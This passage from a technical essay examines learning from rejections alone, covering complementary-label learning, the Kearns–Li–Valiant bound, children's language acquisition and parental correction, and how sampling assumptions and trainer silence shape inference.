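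This test is demanding because it uses acceptable replies that have only the required features. On typical acceptable replies, the learner could do well without any evidence. Suppose the rule requires a particular set of at least 50 out of 100 features, and an acceptable reply has each of the other features half the time. Acceptable replies then have at least 75 features on average, while random replies have about 50. A learner that accepts any reply with at least 63 features will rarely make a mistake on these replies, but it has not found the rule. If the rule requires 50 features, this learner forbids the reply that has only those 50, which is over-restriction.

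The theorem is also consistent with the exponentially falling error rates in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Those rates are for learners that see both kinds of example, and their constants may depend on the target and on how the examples are sampled. The error could therefore stay high for a very long time before it starts to fall.

### The same rules from accepted replies

Learning these rules from positive examples is easy. The learner starts by requiring every feature, then drops any feature that an accepted reply lacks. It never drops a feature the rule requires, so its only possible mistake is to forbid an acceptable reply.

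An unneeded feature stays on the list only if every accepted reply so far happened to have it. If acceptable replies have each unneeded feature half the time, the chance of this after m replies is $2^{-m}$. With 100 features, 14 accepted replies leave less than a 1% chance that any unneeded feature survives. For other distributions of acceptable replies, a standard argument shows that

$$m \ge \frac{n}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln n + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

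examples are enough for the learner to misjudge at most a fraction ε of acceptable replies, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 features, 10% error and 95% confidence, this comes to about 7,600 examples. That is a lot more than 14, but it grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

When a rule requires several features, an accepted reply shows that none of the features it lacks is required. A rejected reply shows only that at least one required feature is missing, not which one. A teacher could avoid this problem by deliberately showing rejected replies with a single fault, but random sampling hardly ever produces them when the rule requires many features. The pattern reverses if any one of several features is enough to make a reply acceptable. A rejection then rules out every feature the reply had, while an acceptance doesn't show which feature was responsible.

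### The information in one rejection

The amount of information in a rejection can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of K equally likely options is right. Learning that a particular option is wrong leaves K − 1 possibilities, so it provides

$$\log_2 \frac{K}{K-1} \text{ bits.}$$

Learning the right answer provides $\log_2 K$ bits.

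| Number of options | Bits from one rejection | Bits from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |

If there are only two options, rejecting one identifies the other. The first rejection among a thousand options gives almost no information, but later ones give more because fewer options remain, and the last, which reduces two options to one, gives a full bit. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* that when there are K classes, K − 1 different rejections of the same item amount to an ordinary label. They also show that a learner wastes information if it treats several rejections of one item as separate examples. After a teacher rules out s classes, K − s candidates remain, but a learner that considers each rejection alone always faces K − 1.

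A rejection can also cover many options at once. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) has the teacher say whether the right label is in a randomly chosen set, and a "no" rules out the whole set. If the set contains half of the options, a "no" gives the learner one bit of information, however many options there are.

### Recovering the right answer from rejection rates

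Even weak rejections can add up to a complete answer if the learner knows how the teacher chose them. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) studies classification problems in which every item belongs to exactly one of K known classes. The learner sees only a *complementary label*, which names one class the item does not belong to. The paper assumes that every wrong class is equally likely to be the label.

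Suppose that, among items that look alike to the learner, a proportion p(k) belong to class k. Nobody rejects class k for those items. For the rest, class k is one of K − 1 wrong classes and receives the rejection with probability 1/(K − 1). The overall rate r(k) at which class k is rejected is therefore (1 − p(k))/(K − 1), and rearranging this gives

$$p(k) = 1 - (K-1)\,r(k).$$

With four classes and rejection rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the learner recovers all four class probabilities without seeing any right answers.

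Two properties of the teacher make this possible. One is the uniform choice of wrong class, which Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, explain how to enforce: pick a class at random and ask an annotator whether the item belongs to it. Each "no" then provides a complementary label of the right kind. (A "yes" provides an ordinary label, which the learner can use as well.)

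The other assumption is that the rejections are correct. The same four rates would arise if the first class were always right and annotators wrongly rejected it 10% of the time, and the learner could not detect this from the rates. Such mistakes are particularly harmful in training because, as *CAVA* (2026) notes, the usual loss functions all move probability away from the class the label names, so a mistaken rejection pushes the model away from the truth.

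When there are many classes, the method needs many labels even if both conditions hold, because the formula multiplies any error in an estimated rejection rate by K − 1. Suppose an item has 1,000 possible classes and annotators give it 1,000 random complementary labels. By chance, more than a third of the wrong classes will not have been rejected, and nothing yet distinguishes them from the right one. The error bound that Ishida and colleagues proved in 2017 has the same weakness. It shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, which is the best rate possible in general, but its multiplier grows with K. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 500 training images per digit, accuracy fell from about 95% with three digits to about 57% with ten. Some of that fall would have happened with ordinary labels too, since ten digits are harder to tell apart than three.

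### Right on average, wrong in training

To train a classifier this way, one needs a loss function that works with complementary labels. The 2019 paper derives one from any ordinary loss. If $\ell(j)$ is the loss the model would incur if class j were right, and the teacher has rejected class k, the new loss is

$$\bar{\ell}(k) = -(K-1)\,\ell(k) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(j).$$

This is an *unbiased estimator*, meaning that its average over all the wrong classes the teacher might have named equals the ordinary loss on the right class.

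But the estimate from a single label can be far from that average. Suppose a model gives four classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, the first class is right, and the ordinary loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right class's probability. The true loss is 0.36. The estimate is 4.15 if the teacher rejects the second class, 1.76 if the teacher rejects the third, and −4.84 if the teacher rejects the fourth. These three estimates average 0.36, but the learner usually gets only one rejection per item and reuses it every time it returns to that item.

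An ordinary loss of this kind cannot go below zero, but this loss can fall without limit as the model pushes the probability of the rejected class towards zero. In their experiments, Ishida and colleagues found that accuracy on new images began to fall once the measured loss turned negative. They added corrections that stop or reverse training when the loss goes too low.

Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, traced the problem to giving each item a single fixed label. The loss became severely negative with fixed labels, but it fluctuated without staying negative when they drew a new wrong class for each item on every pass through the data. They then compared the unbiased loss with simpler, biased losses that just lower the probability of the rejected class. The training steps these produce vary far less from label to label. On a standard set of images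 in ten classes, one network reached 10.9% accuracy with the unbiased loss, barely better than guessing, and between 47% and 51% with the biased ones. With the corrections from 2019, it reached at most 37%.

The unbiased estimator is well suited to measuring a fixed classifier's performance on fresh data, because errors in opposite directions cancel, and Chou and colleagues do not dismiss it. During training, however, the data are fixed and the classifier changes, so a flexible classifier can exploit the errors in particular labels.

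### Recent uses of complementary labels

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, apply the method to measuring performance. Their aim is to evaluate language models on questions too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be able to say that the problem is not the heart. If a model avoids the rejected option on a proportion q of questions, its accuracy is

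$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

A model that picks the rejected option on 5% of four-option questions has an accuracy of 85%. A wrong answer matches the rejected option a third of the time, so the model is wrong on 15% of the questions.

This estimate needs $n\,(1 + (K-2)/A)$ complementary labels to be as precise as one made from $n$ ordinary labels. For a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, that is 3.5 times as many. For a model with 20% accuracy and 16 options, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues' estimates from rejections alone were very unstable on a task much like the second case, sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On most of their other benchmarks, the estimates were close to the accuracy measured with all the right answers. But they generated the rejections from answer keys, so the experiments do not show how reliable real specialists would be.

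Training with many classes has needed a different approach. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with uniformly chosen wrong labels, the best method tested reached only about 6% accuracy on images in 100 classes. The researchers then deliberately made the choice non-uniform by grouping similar images, assigning each group a fixed set of four candidate labels, and asking an AI model to choose one that did not apply. Accuracy rose to 46.7%. Training on the same model's direct guesses at the right class gave only 36.5%, so in this case asking the model for a wrong label was more useful than asking for the right one.

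The gain comes from information in the rejection beyond its literal meaning. Suppose each of 100 classes had its own random set of four possible wrong labels. Any one label would then appear in the sets of only about four classes, so a learner that knew the sets could narrow the 100 possibilities to those few. That gives over four bits of information, while knowing only that one class is wrong gives 0.014. But the learner has to know which wrong labels go with which classes. Mai and colleagues estimated this from five correctly labelled images per class, so their learner did not work from rejections alone.

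### Open-ended text

Most of these conditions fail when a language model writes freely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. That is too many to list, and the learner gains almost no information from ruling out one of them. It will also rarely see the same long reply twice, so it cannot estimate how often each one is rejected.

There is also usually more than one acceptable reply, as in the chatbot example, where two of the eight are acceptable. If the teacher rejects the six bad replies equally often, the formula for p(k) gives each acceptable reply a probability of 1 and each bad one a probability of −1/6. A learner could correct the formula if it knew that exactly six replies were bad, but that number is part of what it is trying to learn.

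People who judge a model's output see what the model tends to write, so they don't sample bad replies uniformly either. A reply may escape rejection because it is good or because it never came up. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may be ill-defined for open-ended problems, and suggest recasting some of these as multiple choice. To find a software fault, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether it contains the fault.

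To rule out more than one reply at a time, the learner has to treat a rejection as evidence about the reply's features. A single rejection can then count against an enormous number of replies, but the learner must work out which feature was at fault, and Kearns, Li and Valiant found that this can take exponentially many rejections. Their bound is for a learner that starts with every combination of required features still possible. A trained language model already has some idea of what people object to, and if that leaves only two plausible faults in a reply, one more rejection may be enough to decide between them. The theorem does not show how much such knowledge reduces the number of rejections needed in practice.

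## What correction does for children learning a language

A learner that sees only rejections lacks positive examples and risks adopting a rule that forbids too much. A child learning a first language has the opposite problem. Children hear huge numbers of acceptable sentences, but adults seldom tell them that a sentence is ungrammatical, so children risk overgeneralising, which means adopting a rule that allows too much.

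Many findings about children therefore apply in reverse, or not at all, to a learner shown only rejected behaviour. Research on correction is the most relevant, because a correction combines a rejection with a positive example, and psychologists have tried to find out what the combination adds.

### The argument from missing corrections

Linguists have used the shortage of negative examples to argue that something other than correction must guide children. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

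1. Children overgeneralise.
2. Grammatical sentences cannot refute a rule that is too broad, because the rule allows them all.
3. Parents rarely correct their children's grammar.
4. Children end up with the right grammar anyway.
5. Therefore, something other than correction restricts the rules that children adopt.

Linguists often call this the logical problem of language acquisition, although MacWhinney (2004) notes that others have named it after Plato, Chomsky, Gold or Baker. Some linguists go further and conclude that the restriction must be innate knowledge of language.

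*The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (Watkins, 1987) gives a standard example of a rule that is too broad. English speakers can say "John gave a dish to Sam" or "John gave Sam a dish". They can also say "John donated a painting to the museum", but not "John donated the museum a painting". A child who concludes from "gave" that the two word orders are always interchangeable has overgeneralised, and no grammatical sentence will contradict that conclusion.

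Children do make errors of this kind. Melissa Bowerman recorded one of her own children, aged two and a half, saying "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry", and noted similar errors at five and older. These errors contradict the linguist C. L. Baker's 1979 suggestion that children never make them, because they innately avoid any rule that positive examples could not later correct.

The second premise is less secure for other errors. A child who says "falled" will hear adults say "fell". This does not strictly refute "falled", since a verb can have two past tense forms, as with "dreamed" and "dreamt". But if the child assumes that each meaning has only one form, hearing "fell" is enough to rule out "falled". Steven Pinker, a psychologist, built this assumption into his theory of how children recover from errors. The assumption helps less with "donated the museum a painting", because children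 learn from verbs like "gave" that one word order does not always exclude the other.

For these harder cases, Pinker proposed that children learn narrower rules from what they hear. A verb can take the "gave Sam a dish" pattern only if it can describe someone coming to possess something and sounds like a native English word rather than one borrowed from Latin. "Mom made Phil the cake" meets both conditions, while "Mom stirred Phil the cake" fails the first. In experiments with made-up verbs, adults and children were more likely to use the pattern with verbs that met the conditions. Watkins points out that people use "radioed" and "xeroxed" in this pattern although the conditions exclude them, and avoid it with "choose" although the conditions allow it. Watkins also asks why children would look for such conditions when their broader rule already fits every sentence they hear.

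### What Gold's theorem adds

Gold proved that some classes of languages cannot be identified from positive examples, which seems to support this argument. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson argues that the theorem gives it very little support, although he also thinks that most of the theorem's critics have misunderstood it.

The theorem concerns how the languages in a class are related, not how complex each one is, so several critics were wrong to take it to mean that a language with complicated grammar is unlearnable. It also covers every possible learner, including those with the biases and limited memories that other critics said set children apart from Gold's learner. It still applies to a learner that prefers simple rules or one that notices which sentences never occur, although Johnson accepts that the second could solve the everyday version of the problem.

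Johnson himself objects to what Gold counts as learning. Gold's learner has to succeed on every sequence of examples but has no deadline. Johnson contrasts this with what children do, which he calls acquiring a language. Almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, learns the local language or something very close to it by about age five. He cites an estimate that this takes about 4.28 million sentences.

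A time limit would make Gold's standard nearly impossible to meet. Suppose there are only two candidate languages, and they share some sentences. An adversary can present shared sentences until the deadline, see which language the learner has guessed, and then continue with sentences from the other language. Children do have something like a deadline, but no one chooses the sentences they hear in order to mislead them.

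The argument works only if "learnable" has the same meaning throughout, and Johnson shows that it fails on both possible meanings. If "learnable" means that children can acquire the language, then natural languages are obviously learnable, but Gold's theorem gives no reason to think that children need corrections or special constraints. If it means identification in the limit, the theorem applies, but nobody has shown that natural languages are learnable in that sense. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculators still work well because the truths they cannot compute do not come up in normal use.

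The argument about real children therefore has to rest on evidence about them and their parents. Much of that evidence concerns the third premise, that parents rarely correct grammar.

### How parents respond to errors

The premise goes back to a study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) of three American children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. Their mothers were no more likely to express approval after a grammatical sentence than after an ungrammatical one, and no more likely to misunderstand the ungrammatical ones. Their approval or disapproval depended mostly on whether the child had said something true.

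Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, found the same pattern of approval in 40 mother–child pairs, ten from each of four age groups between two and five. But they also found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones, while mothers of older children did not.

Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, studied a wider range of responses in recordings of four mothers at home with their two-year-olds. On average, only 3% of the mothers' immediate responses explicitly corrected the child, and these corrections were about meaning. For instance, when one child said "orange juice", the mother replied that it was not orange. About a quarter of responses were clarification questions, such as "She has a hat on?", and about half continued the conversation.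 All four mothers mostly continued the conversation after a well-formed utterance, but three most often asked a clarification question after an ill-formed one.

A child could therefore treat a clarification question as a sign that something was wrong, but the sign is unreliable. One mother questioned 28% of her daughter's well-formed utterances. Watkins describes another mother who repeated or questioned 53% of her child's errors but gave no negative feedback after 37%. The reason for a question can also be unclear. When a child said only "hat" and the mother asked "She has a hat on?", the problem could have been the child's meaning, the word or the grammar. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges to classify the errors behind such responses, and the judges could do so reliably only for mispronunciations such as "evelator".

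Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) concentrated on reformulations, in which an adult restates in conventional form what the child seems to have meant. They studied five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French. Adults reformulated the children's errors more often than they repeated correct utterances.

These studies show that parents respond differently to errors than to correct sentences, but they don't always show that parents intend this as feedback. Adults mostly speak grammatically, so they rarely repeat a child's ungrammatical sentence word for word. Exact repetitions therefore tend to follow correct sentences even if the adult pays no attention to grammar. A child who could detect this difference could still use it.

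### How much a noisy signal reveals

Suppose that a mother asks a clarification question after half of her child's ungrammatical sentences and a quarter of the grammatical ones. A question then doubles the odds that the sentence was ungrammatical, and any other response reduces them by a third. If the sentence is in fact ungrammatical, each repetition of it raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of

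$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.144.$$

To go from even odds to 99 to 1, the log odds have to rise by ln 99, or about 4.6, so the child would need to say the sentence about 32 times. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, concluded that the feedback that researchers had reported was even weaker. By his calculation, a child would have to repeat a sentence verbatim at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. He also argued that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error.

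Children do not repeat the same sentence 85 times and tally the responses. A child could learn faster by combining the responses to different sentences that contain the same error, but would need to know which sentences share an error, and the responses do not make that clear. Kearns, Li and Valiant's learner faced a similar difficulty, since each rejected reply might lack any of several required features.

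Demetras and colleagues were more optimistic. They pointed out that children already learn from statistical patterns with many exceptions, such as the word endings that tend to go with nouns or verbs. They also suggested that a child works on only a few rules at a time and can ignore feedback about everything else. This would reduce the number of possible explanations for a puzzled response. But it would not explain how the child avoids abandoning correct rules when a parent questions a well-formed sentence, which they considered the more serious problem. They thought children might wait for several such responses before changing a rule.

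### Whether recasts work as corrections

Even if parents give useful feedback, children may not use it. In *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) tested this by looking at *recasts*, in which an adult repeats a child's sentence with an error repaired, in the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah. They first examined more than 9,000 uses of nouns that need an article or a similar word in English. The children left that word out almost half of the time.

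In one exchange, a child said "Sun fall down" and an adult replied "The sun fall down?" The reply adds the missing article but repeats the verb error. A child who treated every recast as a full correction would conclude that "fall" was right.

Morgan and colleagues found no reliable immediate improvement after recasts, although errors should have become rarer if recasts worked as corrections. Over periods of weeks, more recasts predicted a lower proportion of grammatical sentences, even after the analysis controlled for how grammatical the child's earlier speech was. The results were similar for more than 4,000 questions, in which the children often left out or misplaced the auxiliary verb, as in "What that can do?"

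These results count against the idea that recasts steadily eliminate errors, but they do not prove that recasts are harmful. The study included only three children, and parents may recast more when a child is about to go through a difficult period, for example because the child is attempting harder sentences. Earlier experiments found that children began using grammatical forms that adults introduced through recasts, but Morgan and colleagues note that a child can add a correct form without giving up the incorrect one.

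Parents rephrase children's sentences that contain errors, but they also rephrase sentences that contain none, as when a child says "He turned the light on" and the parent replies "Yes, he turned on the light." A child who does not yet know the grammar cannot tell these two cases apart, and may take the parent's rephrasing, called a recast, as a second way of saying the same thing. On this interpretation, the recast gives the child a positive example but no rejection, so it is not a correction.

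A child who recognises an error still has to work out the rule. If an adult changes "See ball" to "See the ball", the child could conclude that every noun needs an article, or only common nouns, or only singular ones. Recasts also make up a small part of what children hear. About 5% of the articles the adults used were in recasts, so the child had far more opportunities to learn the rule from other sentences.

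Morgan and colleagues add that even perfect correction would not give a child everything that Gold's model provides. A parent can correct only the errors the child makes, while Gold's informant eventually labels every sentence. Jain and Kinber showed that counterexamples to a learner's own guesses are often enough, but their teacher can inspect the learner's whole hypothesis, while a parent hears only the sentences the child says. A parent cannot correct a rule that allows "donated the museum a painting" until the child says something of that kind.

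### Errors and correct forms side by side

Observational studies cannot easily isolate the effect of a correction, because parents choose when to give one. Matthew Saxton's 1997 experiment on his *contrast theory* avoided this problem. According to the theory, a correct form helps most when an adult says it directly after the child's error, because the child then hears the contrast between the two forms and has a reason to reject the incorrect one. The same form elsewhere in a conversation is only a positive example.

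Suppose a child learns the made-up verb "gling" and says "glinged". If the adult immediately replies with "glang", the child can see that "glang" belongs where "glinged" was. A child who just hears "glang" in some other sentence might not realise that it replaces "glinged".

Saxton taught 36 children, with an average age of five, six new irregular past tenses. Each child heard some correct forms directly after an error and others simply as positive examples. When a correct form had followed an error, the children used it more often and persisted less with their errors.

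The children also stopped using the incorrect forms, which is evidence against the idea that children treat every correction as an optional alternative. But the experiment measured only immediate effects. It also tested irregular past tenses, and a child who assumes that each verb has one past tense could eventually correct those errors from positive examples alone. The experiment does not show that corrections solve the harder problem of learning to reject sentences like "donated the museum a painting". Watkins had noticed a similar mismatch in the observational research, which mostly covered two-year-olds, while the constructions behind the logical problem appear later in childhood.

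The experiment also does not show how well children would do with rejections alone, because they heard the correct form in both conditions. Saxton's comparison was like the one in the chatbot example between the full correction, which left two possible rules, and its positive half alone, which would have left four. He did not test the equivalent of the bare rejection, in which an adult would say only that "glinged" was wrong.

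The children would have learned very little from such a rejection, because it leaves every other candidate, such as "glang" or "glung", possible. If children assume that each verb has only one past tense, hearing "glang" rules out the others. This assumption can therefore make up for missing rejections much more easily than for missing positive examples.

In principle, this assumption would have made the two conditions equally informative, since a child who knew that "glang" was a past tense of "gling" could infer that "glinged" was wrong. Saxton's result suggests that children do not always draw this inference on their own, and that placing the two forms together helps them do so.

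### Adults who learn from negative examples

Experiments on how adults learn concepts come closer to testing rejection alone. Participants typically see figures that vary in features such as shape and colour, and have to work out which features define the concept. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1953) compared people who saw only positive instances with people who saw only negative ones. People could learn from negative instances, but they found it harder, even when both sets contained enough information to determine the same concept.

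Unlike Kearns, Li and Valiant's learner, Hovland and Weiss's participants had enough information, so the extra difficulty they still had with negative instances reflects how people use information. Negative instances would have been no harder for a computer program that checked every possible concept against every instance. The result is therefore a warning about human learners, but it gives no reason to expect the same weakness in every other learner.

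The experiment also depended on a limited set of possible concepts. Nobody could work out English grammar from a short list of ungrammatical sentences.

An experiment with college students seems to point in the opposite direction. In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970), one group heard "right" after correct answers, the other heard "wrong" after incorrect ones, and both heard nothing otherwise. The group that heard "wrong" did significantly better, even though the researchers had controlled for how often each group received feedback.

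These students, however, could also learn from their own correct answers, because whenever they heard nothing, they could conclude that the answer was right. Hovland and Weiss's participants saw only negative instances.

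## What can be read from silence and from the choice of rejected examples

For the students who heard only "wrong", silence meant that an answer was right, but for those who heard only "right", it meant that the answer was wrong. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the teacher's habits, which a learner has to know or guess.

Linguists have long discussed *indirect negative evidence*, which means inferring that something is not allowed because it never occurs. For example, a child who has never heard "donated the museum a painting" might conclude that it is ungrammatical. A learner that sees only rejections can make the opposite inference, that whatever is never rejected is allowed. Both inferences depend on a *sampling assumption*, the learner's belief about how the examples were chosen. With the right assumption, rejections can make an overly strict rule improbable, but they can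 never refute it.

### The odds after twenty rejections

Suppose that the learner in the chatbot example is again left with "accurate and polite" and the rule that requires all three features, which disagree only about the accurate, polite and long reply, and that it considers the two rules equally likely. "Accurate and polite" forbids six replies, and the stricter rule forbids seven. If the teacher draws each rejection evenly from everything the true rule forbids, a given bad reply comes up with probability 1/6 under the first rule and 1/7 under the second. Each rejection of a reply other than the disputed one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "accurate and polite" by

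$$\frac{1/6}{1/7} = \frac{7}{6}.$$

The odds reach about 4.7 to 1 after ten such rejections and 22 to 1 after twenty. If the disputed reply were forbidden, the chance of its not appearing in twenty draws would be less than 5%.

*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) calls this way of choosing examples *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, the teacher picks a reply without regard to the rule and then labels it. Each of the eight replies then has a 1/8 chance of being picked whichever rule is true, so rejecting a reply that both rules forbid doesn't change the odds between them, and only a label on the disputed reply would.

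The inference depends on what the teacher does with acceptable replies. Suppose the teacher draws evenly from all eight replies but passes on only the bad ones. The learner then sees an even draw from the forbidden replies, and the factor of 7/6 applies. If the learner could also count the replies the teacher had dropped, each one would double the odds in favour of "accurate and polite", which allows two of the eight replies where the stricter rule allows one. The rejections would then add nothing. The factor of 7/6 is the average effect of the dropped replies on the odds when the learner cannot count them.

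Larger problems make the inference far slower. With 40 features, a rule that requires 20 of them allows $2^{20}$ of the $2^{40}$ possible replies, and a rule that requires one more allows $2^{19}$. A rejection that fits both rules favours the more permissive one by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{40}-2^{19}}{2^{40}-2^{20}} \approx 1 + 2^{-21}.$$

At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about six million rejections. Strong sampling therefore does not avoid the exponential bound of Kearns, Li and Valiant, which already assumes that the teacher draws evenly from the bad replies. If the learner instead saw accepted replies, drawn evenly from those the true rule allows, each one that fit both rules would favour the stricter rule by a factor of two, so five would be enough for odds of 32 to 1.

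### When an absence means something

These cases follow a common formula. Let q be the chance that any one rejection would fall on the disputed behaviour if that behaviour were forbidden. After t rejections that all fall elsewhere, the odds that the behaviour is allowed have grown by a factor of

$$(1-q)^{-t} \approx e^{qt},$$

where the approximation holds for small q. Odds of 20 to 1 require qt to be about 3. In the small example q is 1/7, and with 40 features it is about $2^{-21}$. Silence about a behaviour is informative only if the teacher would have been likely to reject it by now.

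In *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, Clark and Lappin (2009) arrive at the same condition for children. They imagine a child who has heard thousands of sentences like "I am happy" and "He is happy" but never "He am happy". The child first infers that "He am happy" is improbable, which is reasonable if the sentences are roughly a random sample. The child then infers that it is ungrammatical, because it is much less probable than similar sentences.

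The second step needs more care, because grammatical sentences can have arbitrarily low probability. If every grammatical sentence had a probability of at least one in a million, there could be at most a million of them. Some ungrammatical sentences also occur, in slips of the tongue, in songs and in the speech of other children, so hearing a sentence once does not show that it is grammatical. Clark and Lappin therefore propose that a sentence is grammatical if and only if its probability exceeds a threshold that varies from sentence to sentence. The threshold could be lower for longer sentences, for example, or for those with rarer words.

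The paper argues that some such constraint must hold if anyone is to learn a language from unlabelled sentences. If two languages could produce sentences with exactly the same probabilities, even a learner that knew all those probabilities could not tell which language it was hearing. With a threshold, the learner can use frequency to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but only for sentences that would be frequent if they were grammatical. The paper does not prove that any particular class of languages becomes learnable this way.

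Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, had objected to inferring prohibitions from absence. A learner that has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause should not conclude that grammar forbids the combination. Any finite sample omits countless harmless sentences, so a learner that treated every absence as a prohibition would adopt one wrong grammar after another. This objection is sound against the unrestricted inference, but a varying threshold avoids it, because a clause containing both words would be rare even if it were grammatical. Scholz also objected that the inferred prohibitions do not amount to Gold's informant, which eventually labels every string, and that objection still stands.

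Clark and Lappin (2013) point out in *Complexity in Language Acquisition* that the absence of an example is uninformative in Gold's model, because the adversary can delay a crucial example for an arbitrarily long time. The absence of a rejection is uninformative for the same reason.

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, reach a more optimistic result by assuming that a computable process with some randomness generates the sentences. Their learner looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces everything it has heard. A grammar that allows too much may be short, but it makes the encoded data longer because it reserves codes for sentences that never occur. With enough data, this extra length exceeds any reduction from using the simpler grammar.

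The same reasoning applies to rejections. Under strong sampling, specifying which forbidden reply the teacher rejected takes $\log_2 7$, or 2.81, bits if the rule forbids seven replies, and 2.58 bits if it forbids six. "Accurate and polite", which forbids six, therefore saves 0.22 bits per rejection. If the stricter rule took three fewer bits to write down, the learner would start out preferring it and switch after fourteen rejections. Chater and Vitányi assume unlimited, error-free data and an ideal learner that no computer could implement, so their result shows that the information is there in principle, but not that a child or a chatbot could extract it.

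### What people infer from the choice of an example

Voorspoels and colleagues tested whether people draw such conclusions. They told 175 psychology students that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain and asked how likely it was that Nirvana's music does too. Across several topics of this form, the average answer was 35%. It rose to 54% when the researchers added a negative example, in this case that the sound of a falling rock does not produce alpha waves.

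Under weak sampling, the fact about the rock should only rule out explanations that include falling rocks, such as "all sounds". But the students also moved from narrow explanations, such as "classical music", towards the broadest one left, "music". Similarly, in a second experiment, with animals, explanations that covered a whole category, such as mammals, outnumbered narrower ones by about two to one without the negative example and six to one with it.

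Strong sampling predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift in the researchers' simulations was too small. They got closer by assuming *helpful sampling*, in which the teacher tends to choose examples that lead the learner to the truth. If only classical music had the property, a helpful teacher would have mentioned a rock band as the rejected example. A teacher who mentions a falling rock instead probably means that the property extends to all music but no further.

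To test this explanation, the researchers told some of another 200 people that earlier participants had chosen the negative fact because it was helpful, and had the rest pick it from 49 face-down cards. The first group extended the property more widely, by 0.41 standard deviations, while the second barely changed their answers (0.07). The researchers also gave the two groups different practice questions to make the cover stories convincing, so the source of the fact was not quite the only difference between them. Everyone started from a positive example, Mozart's music, so the experiments show how people interpret a rejection alongside an acceptance, not on its own.

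A helpful teacher could greatly reduce the number of rejections needed in the chatbot example. Suppose the teacher rejects one reply for each required feature, each lacking only that feature, and then stops. If the learner knows this policy, two rejections identify "accurate and polite", because a teacher who also required brevity would have rejected the accurate, polite and long reply too. If the rule requires 20 of 40 features, the teacher needs 20 rejections, whereas random ones would run into the millions. But the learner has to assume that the teacher has finished, so if something interrupts the teacher after 19 rejections, the learner will adopt a rule that is too permissive.

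Whether a learner uses absences also depends on what it is trying to learn. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, distinguish two kinds of learner. A *generative* learner models how the examples arise, so it can detect when an expected example does not appear. A *discriminative* learner learns only how to label examples, and an example that never appears provides no label to learn from.

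In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (2016), Hsu and Griffiths showed that adults may or may not treat a missing word order as ungrammatical, depending on how the examples are presented. Participants learned an invented language of three-word sentences that described cartoon animals. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another. Some participants heard the grammatical sentences from a speaker of the language and the ungrammatical ones from someone who did not speak it. The rest judged each sentence themselves and then found out whether they were right. Both groups got the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical. Those who had listened to a speaker overwhelmingly judged the missing word order ungrammatical, while most of the others accepted it.

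The sorters had noticed the missing word order too. When they made up sentences with that verb, they used that order only 20% of the time, so they knew it was unusual but did not treat this as evidence that it was ungrammatical. The difference in judgements recurred with a larger set of verbs and with rules about contractions. The difference was only marginally significant in a further experiment in which the listeners heard no ungrammatical sentences. All the participants were adults, so the results do not show that children reason in the same way.

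When a learner sees only rejections, every label is "bad", so a discriminative learner can predict all the labels perfectly by forbidding everything. A generative learner also models how the teacher chooses examples, which gives it a reason not to do this. If every kind of reply were forbidden and the teacher sampled evenly, the teacher would eventually reject replies of every kind, so a kind it never rejects is probably acceptable.

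### Trainers who stay silent

Silence can also follow a particular action, and its meaning then depends on the trainer. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues describe trainers by how often they stay silent after correct actions and after mistakes. A *punishment-focused* trainer objects to mistakes and usually ignores correct actions, so silence suggests approval. A *reward-focused* trainer does the opposite, so silence suggests a mistake. A balanced trainer responds equally often to both, so the learner can infer nothing from silence.

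Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The probabilities of silence are then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-,$$

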